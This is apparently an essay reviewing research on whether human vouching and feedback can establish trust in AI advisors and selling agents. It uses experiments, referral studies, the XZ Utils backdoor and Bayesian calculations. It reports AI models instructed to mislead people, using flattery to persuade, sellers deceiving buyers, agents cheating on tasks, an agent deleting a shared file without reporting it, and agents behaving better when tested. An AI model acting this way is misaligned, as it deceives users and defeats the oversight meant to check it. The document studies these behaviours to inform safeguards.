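Ground-truth feedback means finding out afterwards whether a judgment or advice was correct. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on how much this feedback matters. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of them with an advisor by text message and answered those five again. The advisor was usually an AI model that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a helpful advisor argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, so the researchers could see how much influence its record had given it.

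The third experiment was the hardest test for the advisor. In the fifth conversation, the AI argued for the wrong answer to the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The table shows the share of the 203 students in these conversations who switched to the wrong answer.

| | After four helpful conversations | After four unhelpful conversations |
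|---|---|---|
| Students saw the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students never saw the right answer | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the advisor's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% may be due to chance. With feedback, students learned to discount an advisor that was always wrong. But everyone who switched was making a mistake, and 67% of the students who had seen the advisor proved right four times gave up a correct answer that they had been almost certain of. Feedback showed them how the advisor had behaved so far, which helps only if the advisor continues to behave that way.

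In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant was unsure about, and the advisor's answer was right about half the time. With feedback, people adopted that answer 95% of the time after a helpful record and 61% after an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. So people usually followed an advisor when they had no firm view of their own, even if they had just seen it proved wrong four times in a row.

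People judged the advisor more accurately when asked about it than when deciding whether to follow it. Those who followed the unhelpful advisor 61% of the time rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. In the second experiment, people got no feedback and relied on all the advisors equally, but they still thought the helpful one had made fewer errors. An auditor may therefore learn more by asking a manager how reliable a purchasing agent is than by counting how often the manager approves its requests.

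People were also poor at telling why an advisor was wrong. They thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had told the AI to mislead them. Someone who vouched for a business and then receives an incomplete order has the same problem. If the cause is a faulty stock list, the owner can fix it, but if the owner is a swindler, the person who vouched should warn everyone.

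### Human advisors, true claims and flattery

In the fourth experiment, some people had GPT-5 as their advisor, others had another participant, and everyone got feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65%. The AI's lead can't have come from its record, because it was already ahead in the first conversation. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', and it used mathematics far more often.

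A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisors. In the final conversation, people adopted the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a gap that may be due to chance. The researchers had assigned answers to the human advisors at random, and many could not explain why the answer was right, which may have kept their good records from helping them. The result therefore doesn't mean that people ignore the records of human experts.

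People could manage without feedback if true claims were much easier to defend than false ones, but the advantage was weak. Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points more successful than one arguing for a falsehood when participants were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point more successful when they were 50% confident. People usually ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when the advantage was smaller. Human advisors were worse than GPT-5 at defending falsehoods. They won people over 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5.

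Flattery was the tactic most consistently linked to success. The odds that an AI would persuade someone were 1.8 times as high when it flattered them, after adjusting for other features of the conversation. Flattery in the AI's first message also predicted success, though part of the overall link may arise because AIs flatter people who are already coming around. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they can't be sure that it caused the persuasion. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, but knowing the subject gave people no protection.

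Participants earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations, so people with money at stake might learn faster. But the feedback was unusually good because it was immediate and indisputable. Someone vouching for a selling agent has had something close to that feedback if they have received a dozen deliveries from it, but none if they have only had a dozen pleasant conversations with it.

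### Knowing whom the feedback is about

People also have to connect feedback to the right source. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 975 people. In each round of a game, a player could keep 10 points or give them to one of two candidates. Points given away tripled, and the chosen candidate chose how many to return. Candidates sent messages beforehand to win the player over, and afterwards the player saw how much each candidate had decided to return.

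In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. In the first experiment, the bots returned 19 points on average and humans 11, and the bots' messages were about two and a half times as long. But when the game did not reveal which candidates were bots, players chose bots 41% of the time and humans 45%. They expected nearly the same return from both, because they attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' selfishness to bots. If players had always chosen the candidate with the longer message, they would have chosen the most profitable one in 76% of rounds, but even in the second half of the game they did so in only 63%.

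In the second experiment, some groups saw a label on each candidate. At first the label hurt the bots' chances, with players choosing them 36% of the time and humans 53%. By the second half of the ten rounds, players chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. In a longer game of 18 rounds, players eventually chose bots more often than humans even without labels.

These results are a good argument for making agents identifiable. Buyers need traceable identities to learn from experience which agents to avoid, although having such an identity is not evidence of good behavior. The label in this game identified only the kind of candidate, however, and all the bots ran on the same generous model. A bot that kept everything could easily have exploited players who had learned that bots pay well.

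### Facts to check and knowledge of the situation

Outside the laboratory, people mostly catch lies with help from other sources. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a survey in which people recalled how they had discovered a lie. Information from someone else accounted for 32% of cases and physical evidence for 18%. People caught only 15% of the lies when they heard them, and about 40% took more than a week to discover. A delay of a week is too long for the dental practice unless someone is holding the payment.

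Junger and colleagues also surveyed 2,864 people in the Netherlands about fraud, most of it online. Of these, 958 were near victims, who had encountered an attempted fraud but not fallen for it. When asked how they had avoided it, 69% of the near victims described recognizing the fraud from what they already knew (people could give several reasons). About 28% had noticed mistakes and 26% had felt distrust. Only 8% had looked for more information, for example by asking other people or calling their bank.

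Knowledge of fraud was associated with a lower likelihood of becoming a victim (0.43 times as high), and every other strategy with a higher one (at least 1.6 times). The people who check are probably those facing more convincing frauds, since someone who recognizes a scam immediately has no reason to call the bank, so we can't conclude that checking makes people easier to cheat. Victims most often said that seeking information could have saved them. The survey relies on people's memories and leaves out frauds that nobody noticed.

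Knowledge of the situation seems to help people detect deception, while demeanor doesn't. Junger and colleagues cite research in which judges with more background information detected deception better. They also cite a meta-analysis in which the best training against online deception improved performance by at least one standard deviation, about three times the average gain from general lie-detection training. Someone vouching for a refurbishing business can use knowledge of the trade to tell whether sellers normally ask for payment before shipping, even if they can't read the owner's face.

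This knowledge is narrow and can go out of date. People who learned to spot phishing emails by their typing errors lost that clue when the emails improved. Someone who knows about tablets also may not know how people cheat tablet buyers. In research that Junger and colleagues describe, victims of investment fraud knew more about finance than non-victims, possibly because their knowledge made them overconfident.

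The evidence on questioning is mixed. Security agents in the airport trial did far better by questioning passengers than by watching them, but extra questions didn't help the buyers in the Amsterdam card game or the visitors at the science festival. This may be because questions help mainly when someone can check the answers against something else, which neither the buyers nor the visitors could do. If the voucher asks the owner which courier collected the last order, the answer is useful because someone can phone the courier to check it.

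### Choosing good people or putting pressure on them

If sellers do better when the person who vouched for them has money at stake, that person may have chosen better sellers or may have pressed them afterwards to deliver. Either would do for a buyer of tablets, but only choosing better sellers requires good judgment. Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015), in *Referrals*, found a way to separate the two explanations.

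In one experiment, a South African lender offered its customers a bonus of 100 rand (about $12) for referring a new borrower. It promised half of them the bonus if it approved the loan, and the other half only if the borrower repaid on time. After approving a loan, the lender phoned the referrer and, in a random half of cases, improved the deal. In those cases, referrers who had been promised a bonus for approval could now earn a second one for repayment. Those who had been promised a bonus for repayment got it immediately, so they no longer had a financial stake in the loan.

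The table shows the share of loans that the lender eventually wrote off.

| | Referrer chose someone for an approval bonus | Referrer chose someone for a repayment bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus depended on repayment afterwards | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| A bonus depended on repayment afterwards | 4.7% | 9.2% |

The two groups in each column had the same reason to choose carefully, so a difference between the rows must come from what referrers did after the choice. A difference between the columns reflects whom they chose, because the two groups in each row had the same reason to apply pressure. Across all four groups, a bonus that still depended on repayment after the choice cut write-offs by about 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 18). Choosing with repayment in mind did not reduce write-offs; the estimated effect is an increase of 4 points, which may be due to chance.

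Bryan and colleagues attribute the improvement to social pressure, since $12 was too little to cover a borrower's debt. Referrers may also have helped or reminded borrowers. They also seem to have tried to choose well, because those who expected a bonus for repayment referred fewer relatives and more coworkers and members of their church.

The finding on choice has two weaknesses. With only about 240 loans, the experiment could have missed a useful improvement of a few points. The lender also checked everyone's credit before approving a loan, so referrers may have known who was reliable without knowing anything the lender didn't. The lender approved 55% of the people they referred and 23% of other applicants, but this may only mean that creditworthy people have creditworthy friends. Bryan and colleagues also cite Beaman and Magruder's experiment on job referrals in India, which did find evidence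 of selection.

### What neighbors know

*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) provides better evidence for acquaintance. The researchers studied owners of very small businesses in Amravati, India. The sample included 1,345 households in nine neighborhoods, according to J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*. The researchers asked people to rank their peers, then gave $100 grants to a randomly chosen third of the owners.

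Grants went to owners at random, so the researchers could compare owners of the same rank with and without one. Peers ranked the owners before the grants were made, so the comparison tests what they already knew, whereas results after someone vouches for a person reflect both knowledge and pressure. The grants earned an average of 9.4% a month overall, and an estimated 24% to 30% among owners whose peers had ranked them in the top third. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) could not distinguish the return in the other two thirds from zero. According to VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India*, following the rankings would have more than tripled the growth the grants produced.

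Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reanalyzed the data. They found one minor coding error, but the main conclusions held.

The lack of a credit check in Amravati probably helps explain why neighbors there succeeded where South African referrers apparently failed, because nobody had already used the easy information. The tasks also differed. Neighbors compared several people whose businesses they could see and predicted who would use money well, while each referrer put forward one person, and the question was whether that person would repay. So there is good evidence that acquaintances can recognize ability, but less evidence that they can recognize who will keep a promise. An acquaintance might know that a refurbishing firm is well run without knowing whether its owner would cheat a distant buyer.

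Acquaintances also have loyalties. When the researchers told half of the people that their rankings would influence who got a grant, those people favored family and friends. Letting other participants hear each report helped, as did paying small sums for reports that matched the community's consensus, according to the *Market Design* blog's summary of the paper (2022). Public vouches for sellers could work similarly if others who know the seller can object. But rewarding agreement is risky, because everyone who has met a charming owner may make the same mistake.

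### Can anyone put pressure on an AI agent?

The borrowers in South Africa had to face the coworker or fellow churchgoer who had referred them. A selling agent has no such relationship with the person who vouches for it. That person could tell the agent that a friend will lose $500 if the tablets don't arrive, and the agent might respond politely, but it has no standing in a community to lose. In the festival game, the threat of being shut off gave the lying chatbot a reason to seem innocent rather than to be honest.

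Financial penalties may work better than disapproval. In the simulated market with forfeitable deposits, GPT-4o sellers deceived buyers less when they could lose money for a false claim. An agent instructed to make a profit can take a penalty into account if it learns of the penalty and somebody detects the lie. But this pressure comes from the rules of the market, and whoever vouches for the agent adds nothing to it.

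But a voucher can put pressure on the operator. A voucher who will lose $500 if the order fails has a reason to phone the refurbishing firm's owner and ask whether anyone has looked in the stockroom. The owner, who was honest but mistaken, would then have discovered the problem. Nobody has run the South African experiment with AI agents, so the size of this effect is unknown. It would probably be small where the voucher is only another customer or the operator is anonymous. It would also disappear if the voucher's stake ended when the buyer paid, as it did for the referrers who got their bonus early.

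Before relying on someone's vouch, a buyer should find out whether that person still has something to lose and whether the operator would take their call.

### Two years of good work

The attack on XZ Utils, compression software that many Linux systems use, is a hard case for anyone who relies on a track record. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless change in October 2021 and kept sending more. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran the project as an unpaid hobby. In 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over control. By the end of that year, Tan could change the code directly and, The Intercept (2024) reports, no longer needed anyone's approval.

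In February 2024, about 28 months after the first change, Tan published a version with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run any command on affected computers without logging in. The programmer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor about five weeks later by investigating the software.

Collin had most of the advantages that should make trust informative. He could test each change, he knew the code better than almost anyone, he had worked with Tan for more than a year before handing over access, and his own project would suffer if he misjudged Tan. He didn't know Tan well, since the timeline records only emails and code. But he was right about Tan's past work, and the early changes look fine even in hindsight.

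An honest contributor and a patient attacker would both have sent good changes. Tan's record was strong evidence against carelessness or incompetence, but hardly any evidence against a plan to misuse the access later. The record also came from work that Collin reviewed, and he needed to know what Tan would do without review. The students who trusted an advisor after four correct answers made the same inference on a smaller scale.

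People remember XZ Utils because trust in a contributor was misplaced, so the case can't show how often long records mislead. Most people who contribute to a project for two years are probably honest. But the attack took someone years of work, while an operator with many AI agents could build hundreds of good records at once. Building a record just to exploit it also becomes more worthwhile as the record allows an agent to do more.

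### When an agent changes after the vouch

Tan may have had the same plan from the beginning. An AI agent with an honest record can suddenly become untrustworthy, because its operator can change its model or instructions while its name and ratings stay the same. New instructions made GPT-5.4 untrustworthy in the simulated second-hand market.

A person's judgment of an AI advisor can become outdated within months if the model changes, even if the instructions hardly change. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 as the advisor in their first three experiments and had to switch to GPT-5 for the fourth because OpenAI had retired the older model. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. When arguing for a false answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements more often (84% against 66%) and never gave in, whereas GPT-4.5 gave in 4.6% of the time.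 The participants also differed, so the new model may not explain all of these changes.

One remedy is to let old evidence expire. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built a rating service called Cairn, in which ratings lose half their weight every three days. The service computes

score = c × average rating + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n / (n + 3)

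Here n is the remaining weight of the ratings, and the average includes one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one. An agent that gets 100 perfect ratings in a day scores 0.98. With no further ratings, its score falls to 0.85 after nine days and 0.50 after thirty, the same as an unrated agent's. A dozen good purchases that a voucher made last year would have no effect on the score.

Chard and colleagues also simulated agents that answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly, as a swindler might. The service caught 95% of them within the simulated period. But the simulated customers knew immediately whether an answer was right, while a buyer of tablets has to wait for the delivery. In either case, some customers are harmed before the agent's score falls. The service also needed most raters to be honest.

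When the simulated agents refused to deal with anyone who had a low score, the service also nearly stopped identifying liars, because nobody was producing new evidence about them. People who vouch or approve face the same problem. A manager who rejects every unfamiliar seller never learns which ones would have delivered.

Expiry works better against gradual decline than against sudden change. A vouch could instead specify the version of the agent it covers, including the model, the instructions and the data sources, and lapse when any of these changes. This would require the operator to report changes honestly, or the agent to prove cryptographically what software it was running. In the case of the twice-sold tablets, such a vouch would have lapsed on the day of the faulty update, a week before the dental practice paid.

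## How much a vouch should change one's belief

Before the dental practice read the vouch for the selling agent, it already had some idea of how likely the tablets were to arrive. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which the vouch should change that estimate. All the practice needs to know about the person vouching is how many times as often they vouch for trustworthy sellers as for untrustworthy ones.

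### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. If the practice thinks there is a 90% chance that the seller is trustworthy, the odds are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. A vouch multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

odds after the vouch = odds before the vouch × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = share of trustworthy agents that get a vouch ÷ share of untrustworthy agents that get one

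In the invented market of 200 agents, 80% were trustworthy, so the odds that an agent was trustworthy were 4 to 1. The voucher accepted 75% of the trustworthy agents and 40% of the untrustworthy ones, so a vouch multiplied those odds by 75/40, or 1.875. That made the odds 7.5 to 1, a probability of 88%. Counting gives the same answer, since 120 of the 136 agents with a vouch were trustworthy.

A voucher who accepts everyone has a ratio of 1, and so does one who tosses a coin. Neither should change anybody's mind.

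Accuracy alone doesn't determine the ratio. Someone who accepts 10% of trustworthy sellers and 1% of untrustworthy ones is right 54.5% of the time when the two are equally common, about the average in lie-detection experiments. But the ratio is 10, so a vouch from this person is strong evidence. Most people instead tend to believe what they hear, so their approval is weak evidence. Becoming stricter would help them only a little. On the usual statistical assumptions, a voucher with the skill implied by Bond and DePaulo's average rates, and strict enough to accept only 10% of honest sellers, would still accept about 6.9% of dishonest ones, giving a ratio just under 1.5.

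### What one vouch is worth

There seem to be no measurements of how often vouchers accept trustworthy and untrustworthy AI agents, so I use figures from lie-detection experiments, in which people believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies. Suppose a voucher accepts honest and dishonest sellers at those rates. A voucher who has only chatted with the seller would probably be worse at telling the two apart, while one who has bought from it a dozen times would probably be better.

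The ratio is 0.61 ÷ 0.53, or 1.15. If a practice was 90% sure of the seller, its odds were 9 to 1. Multiplying them by 1.15 gives 10.4 to 1, so it should now be 91% sure. If it had no idea either way, it should go from 50% to 53.5%. A refusal carries just as little information. This voucher turns away 39% of honest sellers and 47% of dishonest ones, so a refusal should lower the practice's confidence from 90% to 88%.

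The table repeats the calculation with other figures from earlier experiments.

| Whose "yes" | Good cases accepted | Bad cases accepted | Likelihood ratio | 90% becomes | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie-detection judges | 61% | 53% | 1.15 | 91.2% | 53.5% |
| Players questioning two chatbots (Candussio and colleagues) | 56.6% | 43.4% | 1.30 | 92.1% | 56.6% |
| Approvers with a short description (Hossain and colleagues) | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.67 | 93.8% | 62.5% |
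| Approvers of an assistant's actions (Yan) | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.33 | 95.5% | 70.0% |
| Approvers with the consequence spelled out (Hossain and colleagues) | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.55 | 97.0% | 78.0% |

Some of these rows measure different things. The festival players knew that one of their two chatbots was allowed to lie, so "accepting" a chatbot means picking the other as the liar. The approvers judged single actions, so their "yes" makes it more likely that the action was requested or harmless, which is a narrower claim than that the agent is trustworthy.

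Refusals in the approval experiments were much more informative than approvals. Yan's participants refused 6% of the requested actions and 60% of the unrequested ones, so someone who was 90% sure that an action was requested should be only 47% sure after a refusal. An auditor who looks only at a manager's approvals therefore misses the more informative decisions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people were about 5.4 times as likely to refuse an unsafe request as a harmless one, with both the worst display and the best. The best display helped because people refused more of the unsafe requests, which left fewer among the approvals.

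A high approval rate also limits how much an auditor can learn from any approval. Suppose 90 of every 100 requests are good. At the 93% approval rate that Salerno and colleagues cite for Claude Code, the best possible reviewer would approve all 90 good requests and 3 bad ones, so an approved request is at most 96.8% likely to be good. At Anthropic's more recent figure of 97%, the maximum is 92.8%, and actual reviewers will fall below it.

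### When a small change matters

Whether one or two percentage points matter depends on how much the practice could gain or lose. Say these tablets cost $600 less than the same tablets from a known shop, and the practice loses its $4,000 if they never arrive. Buying makes sense if the odds of delivery are better than 4,000 to 600, a probability of 87%.

A practice that starts at 95% should buy, and one that starts at 75% should go to the shop, whatever the lie-detection voucher says. The voucher's answer changes the right decision only if the practice starts between about 85% and 89%. With a voucher as discerning as the approvers in the last row of the table, the range would be 65% to 97%. So a weak vouch has some value, but most buyers could make the same decision without it.

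### Five people who agree

If five vouchers judge independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Five vouches at 1.15 each have a combined ratio of 2.0, which raises confidence in the practice from 90% to 95%. Reaching 99% would take about 17 such vouches.

Unanimous support is also rare when each person's judgment is this noisy. All five people would accept only 8% of honest sellers and 4% of dishonest ones. If a majority of the five were enough, 70% of honest sellers and 56% of dishonest ones would pass, a ratio of 1.26.

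Independence is the harder condition to meet, since people tend to misjudge the same smooth liars and awkward truth-tellers. Suppose 64% of honest sellers and 54% of dishonest ones have a polished manner, and each voucher accepts 90% of polished sellers and 10% of the rest. Each voucher then accepts 61% of honest sellers and 53% of dishonest ones. When all five accept a seller, the combined likelihood ratio is only 1.19, and it would be the same with a hundred vouchers. Their agreement shows only that the seller is polished, which is weak evidence of honesty. If every selling agent is designed to have the same manner, that manner is not evidence of honesty.

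### Passing a verdict along

Sometimes the practice won't hear from the person who met the seller. It hears from somebody who heard from that person. Suppose the first judge is right about the seller 54% of the time. The second judge never meets the seller and has to decide whether the first judge's verdict is correct, reversing it if it seems wrong. If the second judge is also right 54% of the time, the final verdict is right when both judges are right or both are wrong:

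0.54 × 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.46 = 0.503

That is 50.3%, and a third judge would bring it to 50.03%. For a chain of n judges who are each right with probability p, the general formula is

share of correct verdicts = (1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ) ÷ 2

A chain of vouches can work if each judge is accurate enough. Two judges who are each right 99% of the time still get 98% of verdicts right together, which is why long chains of digital certificates can work. A second judge who simply repeats the first verdict keeps accuracy at 54%, but then the second vouch adds no information, as when one software project copies another's list of trusted contributors.

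### Asking until somebody says yes

A seller usually decides which vouches a buyer sees. Suppose a selling agent may approach up to five vouchers and stops at the first one who accepts. An honest seller fails to get a vouch only when all five refuse, which happens with probability 0.39⁵, or 0.9%. For a dishonest seller, the probability is 0.47⁵, or 2.3%. So 99.1% of honest sellers and 97.7% of dishonest ones end up with a vouch. The ratio of these two rates is 1.01, so a practice that was 90% sure the seller was honest should now be 90.1% sure.

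Better vouchers don't solve the problem of repeated attempts. For the hypothetical voucher who accepts 75% of trustworthy agents and 40% of untrustworthy ones, allowing each agent five attempts lowers the likelihood ratio from 1.875 to 1.08.

Sellers can also choose whom to ask, so a dishonest seller who knows the vouchers' reputations can pick the most trusting one. Judges differ little in accuracy, but those in the data Levine et al. (2021) used differed a lot in how readily they believed people. On average they judged 63% of answers true, with a standard deviation of 9 points, so a judge two standard deviations above the average would believe about 81%.

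The remedy is to publish refusals. Suppose the practice can see that four people refused to vouch for the seller before a fifth agreed. The signed vouch would be mildly reassuring on its own, but combined with the four refusals it gives a likelihood ratio of 0.55, so the practice's confidence should drop from 90% to 83%.

### Counting what agents do

A buyer could instead rely on tests that run an agent many times and count how often it misbehaves. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Scores range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that was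 supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a file that another team was still using, without reporting it.

Suppose a buyer knows that an agent runs on one of those two models but not which. One clean run is 2.7 times as likely from GPT-6.2 Astra as from the other model (99.2% against 37.2%), which makes it stronger evidence than a lie-detection vouch. Gemini 4 Neon is harder to distinguish from GPT-6.2 Astra because it cheated in only 8.0% of runs. For that pair, the ratio for one clean run is only 1.08, which is slightly weaker evidence than the vouch. But tests can be repeated, and a hundred independent clean runs would be about 1,900 times as likely from GPT-6.2 Astra as from Gemini 4 Neon.

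Independence matters here too. A model that always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would also score 8%, but a hundred runs of one of the other 23 would show no cheating. Having few scenarios also leaves wide margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain. But margins of that size could not explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

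Test scores also depend on the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure. But stricter wording increased cheating in four models. The dental practice doesn't know what the refurbishing firm has told its agent, so it doesn't know which rate applies.

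Testers can also miss cheating. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs, whereas an earlier audit he cites found it in 3.4%. The models and prompts differed, but some of the gap may come from how carefully people looked. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

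A low rate of cheating on tasks is also only one part of trustworthiness. Faisal reports that the ranking reverses for resistance to hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, with Google's newest models among the best. A buyer of tablets might care more about that. None of these tests includes the refurbishing firm's stock list, and a model that never cheats will still sell the same twenty tablets twice if last night's list shows them as available.

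These tests still depend on human judgment, since someone at Gray Swan decided what counts as cheating. Outsiders can't check every such decision, because the company keeps its test items private so that developers don't train on them. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. Still, its published scores come from a stated procedure that a rival could imitate and dispute, while the practice has no such procedure behind its voucher's good impression.

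### The argument against human anchors

These calculations support an argument that a person's judgment is a poor place to stop a chain of trust:

1. A trust anchor has to separate trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones.
2. People barely separate honest people from dishonest ones.
3. AI agents are no easier to judge than people.
4. Adding more vouchers doesn't help.
5. So people's judgment can't anchor trust among AI agents.

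Each of the first four claims is open to a serious objection.

**An anchor has to separate good agents from bad, but accountability can work without telling them apart.** Suppose the practice could trace the seller's owner and expect to recover $3,000 of its $4,000. It would then be risking $1,000 to save $600, so buying would make sense at 62.5% confidence in the seller instead of 87%, even though nobody has learned whether the seller is honest. Accountability can also make good behavior more common. In the South African loan experiment, write-offs were roughly 17% when referrers had no bonus at stake and 7% when they did. That raises the odds of repayment from about 5 to 1 to about 13 to 1, as much as seven independent lie-detection vouches would. There was no sign that the referrers with a bonus at stake had chosen better borrowers.

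This objection shows that the claim is wrong as a general rule. The claim still holds when the person vouching has nothing at stake and no influence over the operator, because that person can offer only a prediction.

People barely separate the honest from the dishonest when they judge strangers by manner and a short statement. They do better when they have facts to compare, as the ratio of 3.55 for well-informed approvers suggests. That figure comes from 20 unpaid volunteers, and the true ratio could easily be 2.5 or 5. The display also showed no benefit over a plain log when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in each case.

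The objection is right that the lie-detection figures shouldn't stand for all human judgment. But if an approver does well because software reliably recorded where a file came from, the anchor is largely the record rather than the approver's judgment, and someone has to make sure the record is true.

AI agents are apparently no easier than people to judge by conversation, at least for untrained festival visitors. But a tester can run an agent again, giving it the same order a thousand times, changing one detail, and comparing the results, while a human seller would remember the first visit. This is especially useful against an agent that lies only occasionally. Candussio and colleagues allowed their deceptive chatbot to lie but didn't require it to, so no single question was sure to expose it.

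Repeated testing catches such agents quickly if they misbehave often. In the simulated second-hand market, 15.4% of sellers' deals were bad. A seller with that rate would have only a 3.5% chance of completing 20 independent test purchases without a bad one. Rare misconduct takes longer to detect, and a tester needs about 300 runs without misconduct to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

This seems to be the best of the four objections, but it supports relying on testers rather than vouchers. Testing also requires access to the agent that will handle the real order, with the same instructions and data. A seller could submit a well-behaved copy, and an agent that recognizes a test might behave better during it.

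Additional independent vouchers help, but slowly. People may also judge better after talking to each other. Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport* describes four experiments by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley in which groups caught lies somewhat better than individuals, but only when the members conferred before deciding. The groups that discussed an AI debate did not improve, so it is unclear when conferring helps.

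Software can also check whether endorsers are independent of one another. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, dismisses evidence that only one person can vouch for as "mere testimony". His company, MolTrust, runs a registry that groups parties whose endorsements overlap heavily, regardless of what they say about themselves. It also penalizes agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three lines of business. This should make it harder for one operator to create many fake endorsers. The registry held only dozens of agents and endorsements when Kroehl described it, and nobody had tested the thresholds against a determined attacker.

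But a map of endorsements can't show that five strangers in five industries have all been charmed by the same owner. Vouches help most when they come from people who each know something different. If one person has received the seller's deliveries, another has counted the tablets in the stockroom, and a third has seen the courier's records, three vouches with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would together raise the practice's confidence in the seller from 90% to 99.6%.
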